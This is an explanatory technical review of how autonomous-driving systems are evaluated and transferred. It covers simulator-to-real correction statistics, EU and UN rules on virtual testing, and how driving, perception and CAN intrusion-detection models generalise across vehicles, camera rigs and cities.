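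Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured more than one of four things: sensor data, software behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Researchers need several of these measurements to trace a wrong test result to its cause.

A convincing test for cars would need several policies, including successive versions whose scores differ by only a few points, because developers have to choose between such versions. Eight policies could each drive 50 randomly chosen situations both on a track and in a simulated copy scanned from it. The engineers would adjust the simulator using four policies and check its predictions on the other four, which would avoid the upward bias in Kadian and colleagues' figure. They would also repeat every track run, for 800 in all, to learn how well one real run predicts another.

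### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator with a known error can still save real tests. Engineers run the model in the same situations in simulation and on the vehicle, measure the average difference, and apply it to a much larger set of simulated runs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = S_all + (R_pairs − S_pairs)

- S_all is the average score over the large set of simulated runs.
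- R_pairs and S_pairs are the average real and simulated scores over the paired runs.

Suppose a car succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In another 50 situations, each tested both in simulation and on the real car, it succeeds 44 times in simulation (88%) and 40 times in reality (80%). The simulated success rate is 8 points too high in these paired tests, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%.

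How precise this is depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is

√( V_S / N + V_D / n )

where N is the number of simulated runs, n the number of pairs, V_S the variance of the simulated results, and V_D the variance of the difference within a pair. Each difference is −1, 0 or +1.

| Method | Pairs that disagree | Standard error (points) |
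|---|---|---|
| 50 real runs alone | | 5.7 |
| Corrected simulation | 4, all successes only in simulation | 4.0 |
| Corrected simulation | 10: 7 successes only in simulation, 3 only in reality | 6.3 |

With four disagreements, V_D is 4/50 − 0.08² = 0.0736, and the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 100 real runs. With ten, V_D rises to 0.1936, which is more than the variance of the real results (0.16). The simulator has the same average error in both cases, but in the second the engineers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring it.

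Luo and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the simulated results by a weight β, which they choose from the pairs:

corrected estimate = R_pairs + β (S_all − S_pairs)

At β = 1 this is the simple correction, and at β = 0 it ignores simulation. With the best β the variance becomes

(V_R / n) × [ 1 − ρ² N / (N + n) ]

where V_R is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. In the case with ten disagreements, ρ is about 0.28 and the best β is about 0.33. The standard error is then 5.4 points, barely better than 5.7.

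Even with unlimited simulation, the variance can fall no lower than (1 − ρ²) V_R / n. At that limit, each real run provides as much information as about five real runs without simulation if the correlation is 0.9, but only 1.3 if it is 0.5. Adding more simulated runs soon helps little. In the case with four disagreements, increasing them from 1,000 to a million would reduce the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.8 points.

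In Luo and colleagues' intersection tests, the method cut the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%, so 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would. On a four-legged robot, the method had almost no effect on the variance because the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but training used up 40 to 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

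The pairs must also be a random sample of the situations that the simulated runs cover. Test teams tend to choose difficult situations for the track, so a difference measured there may not apply to ordinary driving. A correction measured for one policy also may not apply to another. If Hickok had subtracted MolmoAct2's 9-point gap from GR00T N1.7's simulated score, the prediction would have been 47%, nearly twice the real score of 24%.

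Rare failures are also a problem. If all 50 pairs agree, V_D is zero and the formula gives almost no uncertainty, although a true disagreement rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives algorithms whose confidence intervals remain valid for small samples. One algorithm computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction, then combines them. However, these intervals provide no information about crashes that happen once in a million kilometres.

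### Betting on a bank of simulators

All these corrections work best when the simulator resembles reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes using many simulators that may all be wrong. The method averages results from real trials only, and uses the simulators to decide how much each trial should count.

Before each trial, every simulator in the bank predicts the average score and its variance. The algorithm combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted earlier trials well, and places a notional bet on whether the next real result will be above or below the current estimate:

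b = λ |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1

Here m and v are the combined prediction and variance, τ is the current estimate, and λ sets how aggressively to bet. After the trial, the algorithm sets τ to the average of all real results so far, weighted by their bets.

The algorithm also tracks imaginary wealth, which grows when its bets are right. If the bets had no predictive value, a starting wealth of 1 would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 by the end. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative. Mahboob and colleagues point out that it does not give the probability that the weighted estimate beats a plain average.

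They prove that the weighted estimate has a smaller expected squared error exactly when its reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias it introduces. This condition is hard to meet. If all trials have the same variance and the weights are unrelated to the results, equal weights give the lowest variance, so unequal weights can only increase the expected error.

In the hardware test, an arm had to move a bucket 102 mm. The test treated the average placement error over 119 real trials as the true value and estimated it from runs of 30 consecutive trials. Most banks of simulators, which were collections of invented probability distributions, gave more accurate estimates than plain averaging, especially in later trials, but a deliberately skewed bank did not. The 90 runs overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests. The best results came from an "ideal" version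 that uses the true average, which no tester has in advance. The method has not yet been tested on a road vehicle, and paired correction is the safer choice where good pairs are available.

### What regulators require

Regulators have to decide when a manufacturer may use simulated tests as evidence of safety. In the EU, the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, devote a part of their third annex to this question. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer must:

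- define the measures that compare simulation with reality, such as detection rates, positions over time or time to collision, and show that the simulator meets the thresholds set for them;
- justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results;
- identify the parameters that affect the results most, and estimate how uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the model's structure carries through to the results;
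- add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty;
- record all this in a "simulation handbook" and keep every version of the simulator used for certification.

The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex in March, partly to make manufacturers extend their safety management to suppliers.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold. This is sensible, because a tolerance that is adequate for parking could be dangerous on a motorway, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement. The regulation also lets manufacturers validate the sensor model, the vehicle model, the whole system, or some combination of these. But only paired runs of the complete system show how errors in the parts affect test results. In the small car's twin, a large steering error had little effect, while a sensor error hid real failures.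 A high correlation is also not enough for approval, because approval depends on the absolute level of safety.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The requirements include a documented safety case, validated virtual test environments and in-service monitoring, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety processes than on explicit performance figures.

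UN delegates are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the issues a workshop left open.

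## Can one model serve different vehicles?

A manufacturer that builds a hatchback, a van and a lorry could train a separate driving model for each. Each model would fit its vehicle closely, but the manufacturer would have to collect data and run tests for every vehicle, including each new design. It could instead train one model on recordings from all three. People who favour sharing disagree about whether the model should also receive a description of the vehicle it is driving. The model can use a description to plan a wider turn for the lorry. Otherwise, it has to infer the difference from how the vehicle responds, or a vehicle-specific layer like the one in *Sim2Real-AD* has to handle it.

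How well one model can serve different vehicles depends a lot on the task. A car and a lorry obey the same equations of motion with different parameter values, and two cameras obey the same geometry, but the messages on two vehicles' internal networks may have almost nothing in common.

### A policy that reads the specification

In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) started with TransFuser++, a driving network trained in the CARLA simulator on a single car, a Lincoln MKZ. The network uses camera and lidar data to plan a series of points to drive through, and a separate controller steers the car along them. Its average driving score was 80 on the Lincoln but only 19 across 27 vehicles from CARLA's catalogue. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

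MVAdapt keeps the part of the network that interprets the scene and adds a second input containing the vehicle's dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheel radius, engine torque and gears. A small network compresses these figures into a summary. An attention mechanism then uses the summary to set how much each feature of the scene influences the plan, so clearance can count for more when the vehicle is wide. Oh and Park trained the new parts on about a million frames of accident-free driving by CARLA's autopilot in the 27 vehicles.

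They then tested it on 31 other vehicles, including some they had held back from the catalogue, such as a very large truck, and some with randomly drawn physical properties. They also adapted two robotics methods, URMA and BodyTransformer, and gave them the same training data and vehicle specifications.

| System | 27 training vehicles | 31 unseen vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, trained on the Lincoln | 19.3 | 28.8 |
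| URMA-style | 33.3 | 24.4 |
| BodyTransformer-style | 36.9 | 23.2 |
| MVAdapt | 78.2 | 63.0 |

MVAdapt's lead over the original network is large, but it had two advantages, the vehicle's specification and training on 27 vehicles. Oh and Park tried to separate their effects on another set of routes. The full system scored 82.5, compared with 28.9 for a version without the part that encodes the specification and 32.1 for a version that simply appended the specification to the other inputs. The specification seems to matter, but the appended version gained very little from it, and the two robotics methods did worse on unseen vehicles than the original network, which was trained only on the Lincoln. Some of these weaker systems may just have been badly tuned.

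Oh and Park also used the same controller, with fixed settings, for every vehicle, so the original network may have planned sensible paths that the controller couldn't follow in a heavy truck. A fairer comparison would use the original network with a controller tuned to each vehicle, which they did not test.

The specification also leaves out tyre stiffness and the steering limit, so in the car-and-van example it would account for the van's longer wheelbase but not its understeer.

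A description of the vehicle was not enough for the held-back truck. MVAdapt completed every route in it but scored only 30 because it committed so many infractions. Oh and Park then retrained the model on 37,000 frames of truck driving, less than 4% of the original amount, and the score rose to 62, about the average for the unseen vehicles.

### Inferring the chassis from its responses

*Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DynaDreamer, which estimates a vehicle's properties from its recent motion rather than from a specification sheet. A specification sheet doesn't show how heavily the vehicle is loaded or how worn its tyres are.

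Its policy practises inside a world model, like comma.ai's, but this world model predicts simple overhead images with the vehicle fixed at the centre. When the vehicle turns, the rest of the image rotates around it. How far it rotates depends on the chassis, so a world model that knows only the steering command can't predict the next image accurately. DynaDreamer deals with this in three steps:

1. A network reads the latest speeds, accelerations, yaw rates and commands. It produces a summary of the vehicle, ψ, and estimates of seven properties: mass, resistance to rotation, the distances from the centre of gravity to the two axles, the cornering stiffness at each axle, and the steering limit.
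2. A bicycle model uses these estimates to predict the vehicle's next movement, and learned corrections add what the equations leave out.
3. The summary ψ adjusts the calculations throughout the world model:

u′ = [1 + γ(ψ)] × u + b(ψ)

Here u is the input to one block of the world model, scaled to a standard range, and γ and b are learned functions that stretch and shift u. Given a bus's ψ, the world model can predict a slower rotation for the same steering command.

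Wang and colleagues trained the system in CARLA on 17 vehicles, from saloons to trucks, and multiplied properties such as mass and tyre friction by random factors between 0.7 and 1.5. They held back two vehicles outside the training range. One was a bus with a wheelbase of 5.63 m, longer than any in training. The other was the Microlino, a 706 kg microcar shorter and lighter than any of the 17. The table gives success rates in town, from 100 drives in each column.

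| System | Training vehicles | Bus | Microcar |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model with no vehicle information | 55% | 71% | 66% |
| Summary given only to the policy | 32% | 54% | 38% |
| Learned summary without the physics | 60% | 92% | 61% |
| DynaDreamer | 69% | 90% | 87% |

The best evidence for including the physics comes from the microcar, where DynaDreamer collided in 10% of its drives, compared with 35% for the version that learned its own summary. On the bus, including the physics made no clear difference.

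All four systems did better on the two unseen vehicles than on the training vehicles, even the one with no information about which vehicle it was driving. None of them hit anything when driving the bus, but each collided in at least 31% of its drives in the training vehicles. The tests on the unseen vehicles were evidently easier for some reason unrelated to the chassis. Comparing the systems on one vehicle is therefore safer than treating DynaDreamer's 90% on the bus as proof that it can handle any vehicle.

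On the highway, DynaDreamer succeeded in 90% of drives on average, compared with 56% for the system with no vehicle information, but the version without the physics did slightly better, at 92%. Wang and colleagues explain that gentle highway curves reveal little about how a vehicle turns, and that driving them requires little of that knowledge. They attribute the policy-only version's poor results in town to practice in a world model that ignored the chassis. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same version had the same disadvantage on the highway and still averaged 84%.

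DynaDreamer predicted the motion of the unseen vehicles accurately, even though its estimates of their seven properties had an average error of 148%. This is the same ambiguity between mass and tyre stiffness, and it does little harm to the driving. But it removes one advantage of on-board calibration, because an engineer can't tell whether the system is working well by comparing its estimates with the specification sheet. Training also used the true values of these properties from the simulator, which somebody would have to measure for a real fleet.

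Neither system has driven a real vehicle. Oh and Park mention an earlier model that drifted two different real cars, adapting to each as it drove, though only for that manoeuvre. DARPA's off-road programme RACER has run one software stack on two very different vehicles. The broadest evidence from real roads still comes from openpilot, and it supports using a shared model with a vehicle-specific layer, at least for passenger cars with an attentive driver.

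### Why moving a camera changes the distances

A camera has no direct measure of distance, so a network has to learn it from clues in the image. One of them is how far below the horizon something touches the road:

y = f h / z

- y is the distance below the horizon, in pixels, at which a point on a flat road appears.
- f is the focal length of the lens, also in pixels.
- h is the camera's height above the road.
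- z is the distance to the point.

Suppose a network was trained with a camera 1.5 m above the road. On a van with the camera at 2 m, the tyres of a car 30 m ahead appear where tyres 22.5 m ahead appeared in training. The car's width in the image, which is the focal length times its real width divided by its distance, still suggests 30 m. The two cues now conflict, and the training data had no examples from which the network could learn which one to use.

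A new lens is harder to detect because it changes both clues in the same way. If engineers replace a lens that covers 65 degrees with one that covers 90, and keep the same number of pixels, f falls by 36%. A car 30 m away then appears to be 47 m away by either clue. This error is dangerous because the vehicle could brake too late.

Many detectors receive the position and lens data of each camera. This may not help if those values were the same throughout training, because the network never had to learn what different values mean.

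### Losses with a new camera arrangement

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of camera arrangement by rendering identical CARLA scenes through 14 arrangements, on vehicles from sports cars to a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle. They trained four object detectors on one arrangement at a time and tested them on the others. When the lens angles differed from those in training, three of the four detectors almost stopped working.

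They also fitted a formula that predicts from the camera data alone which arrangements will cause the largest losses. On arrangements not used in the fitting, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.72 to 0.80 for three detectors, but only 0.10 for the fourth. A manufacturer could use a formula like this to judge in advance which of its vehicles will need the most work.

When Bader and colleagues removed one term at a time from their formula, the lens-angle term mattered most for two detectors and the camera-position term for a third. They conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight, but the weights appear to be in different units. For one detector they are 2.43 per metre of movement and 0.23 per degree of lens angle, so moving a camera by half a metre counts for about 1.2, and changing the lens from 65 to 90 degrees counts for 5.7.

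Training on several arrangements only partly solved the problem. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of six arrangements, keeping the total amount of data the same as before. On three unseen arrangements, it was 38%, 71% and 48% less accurate than detectors trained on those arrangements. More training data might have improved its accuracy.

Losses are at least as severe on real recordings. *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on one public driving dataset on another, using nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft, which were recorded with different cameras. The table gives the average precision for detecting vehicles, a score from 0 to 1 that missed vehicles and false detections lower.

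| Trained on → tested on | Unadjusted | With CoIn3D | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

CoIn3D reaches 62 to 73% of the accuracy of a detector trained on the target, without using any target data. It corrects the network's image features for focal length and gives the network, for each pixel, the distance at which the road would be and the direction in which the camera is looking. It also rebuilds the recorded scenes in 3D and renders new training images from random camera positions.

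In the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, the rendered images alone did not help (0.04), the camera information alone raised the score to 0.22, and the two together raised it to 0.38. Using the rendered images and correcting only for focal length gave 0.33. The datasets also come from different places, which may explain part of the remaining gap. But because the remedy deals only with cameras, differences between the cameras probably caused most of the original loss.

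### When the correct camera position does harm

Moving the cameras also makes planning worse. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that plan a path directly from images, using nuScenes scenes re-rendered from altered camera positions. With the cameras in their original positions, World4Drive planned paths that were on average 0.48 m from the human driver's. The error grew to 5.0 m when the cameras were 0.7 m lower, and to 7.1 m when they were 1 m further along the car. The error of VR-Drive, which had trained on rendered views from many positions, never exceeded 0.72 m.

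Hashimoto and colleagues tried to get the same robustness without rendering new views, by adding a large pretrained network that estimates depth. This worked well for cameras that were higher, lower or tilted, but the error was still 6.6 m with the 1 m shift. When they gave the network the old camera positions in place of the true ones, the error fell to 0.51 m. The true positions had increased the error because the network had trained with only one set of positions and could not handle another. Together with the CoIn3D results, this suggests that a description of the cameras helps only if the training views vary along with the description.

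A small error doesn't prove that a network drives well, as comma.ai's lane tests also showed. The lowest error, 0.29 m, came from a program that ignores the cameras and extrapolates from the car's own motion. But a rise in error from 0.5 to 7 m does show a serious failure.

A manufacturer can often make the varied views from recordings it already has. In a Mercedes-Benz study, *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated a move from an SUV to a subcompact, with the cameras 50 cm lower and closer together. Converting the SUV's recordings into views from the smaller car improved every detector they tested. Each scene takes about an hour and a half to compute, so 700 scenes would take over 1,000 hours on one machine. This is still likely to be cheaper than sending out another car and paying people to label what it records.

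Rendering doesn't remove the need for on-board calibration. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that single-camera detectors work poorly when the camera's position is unknown, and lists this as an open problem.

### Normal traffic on a vehicle's network

The computers that control a car's engine, brakes and steering exchange short messages over a shared network, usually a CAN bus. Each message carries an identification number and up to eight bytes of data. It includes no proof of who sent it, so an attacker with access to the network can send false messages. An intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from it. The same approach can reveal a faulty component.

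The CAN standard fixes the structure of a message, but each manufacturer decides which identification number each component uses and how the bytes encode a quantity such as speed. Lampe and Meng (2023) found in *can-train-and-test* that even two Chevrolets, a 2011 Impala and a 2016 Silverado, shared only some identification numbers, and that the Silverado often sent more data under the shared ones. A detector trained on one vehicle may therefore flag another's ordinary messages as suspicious or miss an attack.

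Lampe and Meng recorded traffic from four vehicles by two manufacturers, with comparable attacks on each, and tested 18 kinds of detector. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. In the first of their four data sets, the average score fell from 0.50 on vehicles seen in training to 0.42 on an unseen vehicle. It fell to 0.46 when the vehicle was familiar but the attacks were new.

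These averages understate the problem, because the published scores for some detectors also count correctly recognised normal messages, which make up more than 97% of the traffic. A detector based on logistic regression scored 0.99 on familiar vehicles and 0.95 on the unseen one. The raw counts show that it caught 33% of attack messages on the familiar vehicles and 4% on the unseen one.

Another detector labels each message by comparing it with the three most similar training messages. Its counts show the two ways a detector can fail.

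| Data set | Attacks caught, familiar vehicle | False alarms, familiar vehicle | Attacks caught, unseen vehicle | False alarms, unseen vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 0.07% | 59% | 21% |
| 3 | 53% | 0.002% | 28% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.02% | 49% | 26% |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal messages that the detector flagged as attacks. On the unseen vehicles in sets 1 and 3, the detector missed more attacks. In sets 2 and 4 it caught more, but only because it also flagged at least a fifth of normal messages. A car's network can carry over a thousand messages a second, so this would mean hundreds of false alarms every second.

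Later work also found that detectors perform differently on different vehicles. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) compared five detectors on seven public data sets, including recordings of identical attacks on two vehicles. Performance varied substantially even between those two vehicles, and the ranking of the detectors could change from one data set to another. The paper also warns that recordings made on a laboratory bench or in a stationary vehicle contain artefacts that don't occur in real driving. *Enhancing Automotive Security with a Hybrid Approach towards Universal Intrusion Detection System* (2025) reports that detectors trained on a Kia or a Hyundai Sonata worked well on conventional cars but had limited success on a Tesla.

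One compromise is to give each vehicle its own small detector and use shared larger models only for difficult cases. In *CANMentor* (2026), vehicles send the larger models altered copies of traffic that their own detectors can't classify confidently, and the answers are used to retrain those detectors. On one vehicle, the share of denial-of-service messages caught rose from 13% to 98%. The larger models classified 96% of the doubtful cases correctly, roughly 40 percentage points more than the vehicles' own detectors.

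Manufacturers could also translate each vehicle's messages into common quantities, such as speed and steering angle, before passing them to a shared detector. A commanded path curvature similarly provides a common quantity for steering different vehicles. This translation requires the manufacturer's message definitions, however, and would discard clues found only in the raw traffic, such as an identification number that the vehicle never uses.

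### Engine wear

Models that predict engine wear have a similar problem, though the differences are smaller. Many researchers train them on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines. Each engine starts with a slightly different amount of wear and runs until it fails, and the model has to use the sensor readings to predict how many flights remain.

All the engines in the collection are copies of one simulated design. A model that does well on the test engines has therefore transferred between individual engines of one type, which is useful to an airline with a uniform fleet. It has not been tested on another design or on a real engine. Tests on real engines are hard to arrange because airlines overhaul the engines long before they fail, so few records continue until failure.

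### Calibration, new data and a fleet test

The evidence supports a rough division between differences that a few measured numbers can absorb and differences that require more training.

| Difference between vehicles | What has worked | Evidence from real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase, steering limit, pedal response | Minutes of calibration | One van, up to 15 km/h |
| Steering response and delay, small camera tilts | Estimation while driving | Many car models, with a driver supervising |
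| Chassis similar to those in training | Specification or estimates as an input, after training on many vehicles | None for general driving |
| Very large truck | A small amount of new driving data | None |
| New lens or large camera movement | Camera data as an input and re-rendered training views | Real images, but no driving |
| New message format | Training on that vehicle's own traffic | Recorded traffic |

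The dispute is most open in the third row, and a company with a mixed fleet could settle it. With eight types of vehicle, for example, it could hold back the smallest and the largest and record the same amount of driving in each of the other six. It would train two shared models on these recordings, one with a description of the vehicle and one without. For each held-back type, it would also train separate models on one, ten and a hundred hours of that vehicle's own driving. Every vehicle would need a properly tuned low-level controller, because poor steering could otherwise be mistaken for poor planning.

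All five models would then drive the same closed course in each held-back vehicle. With 60 runs per model in each vehicle, as in the proposed test of simulator fidelity, the total would be 600 runs. Engineers could repeat some runs with the cameras mounted at the height used in training, to separate the effect of camera height from that of the chassis. They should also give the first shared model a false description, such as the van's figures while it drives the lorry. If the model drives just as well with the false description, it isn't using the description.

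A manufacturer can decide between a shared model and separate ones by measuring how many hours of its own driving a separate model needs to match the shared one. If one hour is enough, the manufacturer may as well train a model for each vehicle, but if a hundred hours is too little, sharing is worth the work of testing every update on the whole range of vehicles. For network detectors, the company can start without staging any attacks, because ordinary recordings from each vehicle are enough to count the false alarms.

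## Do driving models work in cities where they were not trained?

A company with a working driving model will usually want to use it in more than one city. The vehicle and its sensors can stay the same, but road layouts, signs, driving habits and sometimes the side of the road people drive on will change. Researchers usually test a model on recorded drives that it did not train on. A high score is weak evidence that the model will work in a new city if those drives follow the same streets as the training drives.

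### How memory of a street can raise a score

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, contains recorded drives from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

score = 100 × N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

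- N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and 0 if it hits another road user.
- D is 1 if the whole car stays on the road, and 0 if any part leaves it.
- T is 1 if the car never comes within a set time of a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- P is the car's progress compared with a safe reference plan, from 0 to 1.
- C is 1 if the ride is comfortable, and 0 otherwise.

Because N and D multiply everything else, a plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres scores zero. Locating the kerb precisely therefore helps a great deal. A model trained on other drives down the same street can recognise the street and recall its shape, including parts that the cameras can't see.

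In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They reassigned whole districts of each city to either training or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each of four models twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The original training set usually included other drives along those streets, while the new one did not.

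| Model | Original version | New version | Loss | Loss where an original training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP serves as a control because it receives only the car's own motion and past path, so it cannot recognise a street. Its loss of 1.5 points must therefore have a cause other than memory of the streets. One possible cause is that the new training set contains about 50% more scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. The three models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, and memory of the streets could explain the part of their loss above 1.5 points.

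Subtracting 1.5 points is only a rough correction, because a different mix of cities may affect a model with cameras differently. The last two columns are better evidence. On streets that no original training drive had passed, the original versions had almost no advantage, and Latent TransFuser's new version did better, though that exception came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. DiffusionDrive's original version also gained about as much from training on another drive down the same street as from training on the test scene itself.

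The maps that some of these models draw of their surroundings support the same conclusion. DiffusionDrive's original version drew the road almost as accurately where no camera could see it as where one could. The new version was clearly less accurate on the hidden parts.

### Pittsburgh held out

Poh and colleagues also removed every Pittsburgh scene from the original training set. On Pittsburgh test scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points, while the model without sensors lost 3.3. In the other cities, all three lost less than one point.

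Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had found no such loss in *Driving on Memory*. DrivoR's Pittsburgh score rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when they left the city out of training. But they used NAVSIM's second version, which adds artificial views from positions beside the recorded path, where a remembered path may be less useful. When Poh and colleagues tested their two models on only the recorded scenes of that version, the losses were 19 and 16 points. The choice of model could also explain the disagreement, because nobody has yet run both tests on DrivoR trained without Pittsburgh.

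Löwens and colleagues also tested DrivoR with its camera images replaced by stored information from earlier drives at the same spot, which contains nothing about the current traffic. This version scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. The car's own speed and braking partly explain the scores without cameras, because they show what the human driver had begun to do. On longer simulated routes, where the model had to deal with other traffic, replacing the cameras with stored information cut the success rate from 30.5% to 9.5%.

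A model's memory of specific streets is useful to a taxi company that serves the same streets every day. It is a problem only when the company uses the model's score on those streets to predict how it will drive elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar countries

A new city also contains things that a model has not met before, such as roadworks with different signs. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, isolated this effect by keeping the place fixed. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same streets and traffic, but one contains something missing from CARLA's standard scenarios. To score a model they took the harmonic mean of its driving score S and success rate R:

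H = 2SR / (S + R)

Across seven learned models, H was on average 16.3% lower on the unfamiliar routes, and the success rate alone was 22.8% lower. A hand-written program with access to the simulator's exact data lost only 1.7%. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended that program for the new scenarios, so its result shows that the routes can be driven, but it doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better.

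The drop in H varied widely around the average. For the four strongest models, H dropped by only 7.2% when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It dropped by 33.6% when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when they needed an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

One of these models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object. It scored 100 at a standard construction site but 0 when the experimenters removed the cones and left the large warning sign. It had evidently learned to change lanes when there were cones, without learning that the lane was blocked. CARLA has few kinds of roadworks, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Models trained on varied real driving may therefore depend on them less. Still, Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests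 real fleets have related problems.

In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on videos from elsewhere. Their dataset contains 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions.

| Training → test | Scene description | Driving decision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
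| Mixed countries → mixed countries | 93.7 | 29.5 | 65.4 |
| China → Europe | 92.6 | 12.7 | 67.5 |
| China → Japan and Korea | 92.5 | 12.8 | 67.2 |
| China → United States | 92.7 | 11.7 | 68.5 |

The model described foreign scenes well but was much worse at naming the right driving decision. The overall score did not fall, because the model predicted the car's short-term path more accurately on the foreign videos. Each row uses different test data, so those videos may contain easier roads. Many of the labels also came from other AI models, and the tested model never controlled a car. The results are therefore only modest evidence that understanding a scene transfers better than deciding what to do in it.

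### Recording local drivers

Driving models can plan less accurately in cities where they were not trained. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a version of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, trained only in Boston. Its planned paths were on average 0.61 m from the human driver's in Boston, but 1.06 to 1.32 m away in three districts of Singapore. The usual remedy is to record people driving in the new city and continue training on the recordings. When the network instead adapted during the drive, it recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy.

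*RoCA* (2025) reports that, on turns in Singapore, further training on local drivers' paths reduced the path error of a Boston-trained SparseDrive from 1.06 to 0.79 m and its collision rate from 0.28% to 0.20%. RoCA's own method, which adapts to local scenes without using the drivers' paths, had about the same path error (0.80 m) and a lower collision rate (0.10%). Local recordings may therefore be valuable even without the correct paths. However, path error was a poor predictor of driving performance in comma.ai's lane tests.

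### Practising on the new city's map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, went further and used no recorded driving from the new city at all. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates drivers in Boston. It then builds a simple simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and trains the policy further there by self-play. Training maximises

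reward − λ × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

- The reward is 1 for reaching the destination, with 0.75 deducted for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
- π₀ is the Boston policy, and π is the policy in training.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is large when π makes an action unlikely that π₀ would probably have chosen.
- λ sets the strength of this penalty, here 0.08.

The penalty keeps the model accelerating and steering like a person, which the reward doesn't cover. The reward can still outweigh the penalty where Singapore's roads require something different, such as keeping left.

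| Policy | Singapore data used in training | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | None | 42% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 3,200 recorded scenes | 55% |
| NOMAD | Map, speed limits and traffic density | 87–94% |

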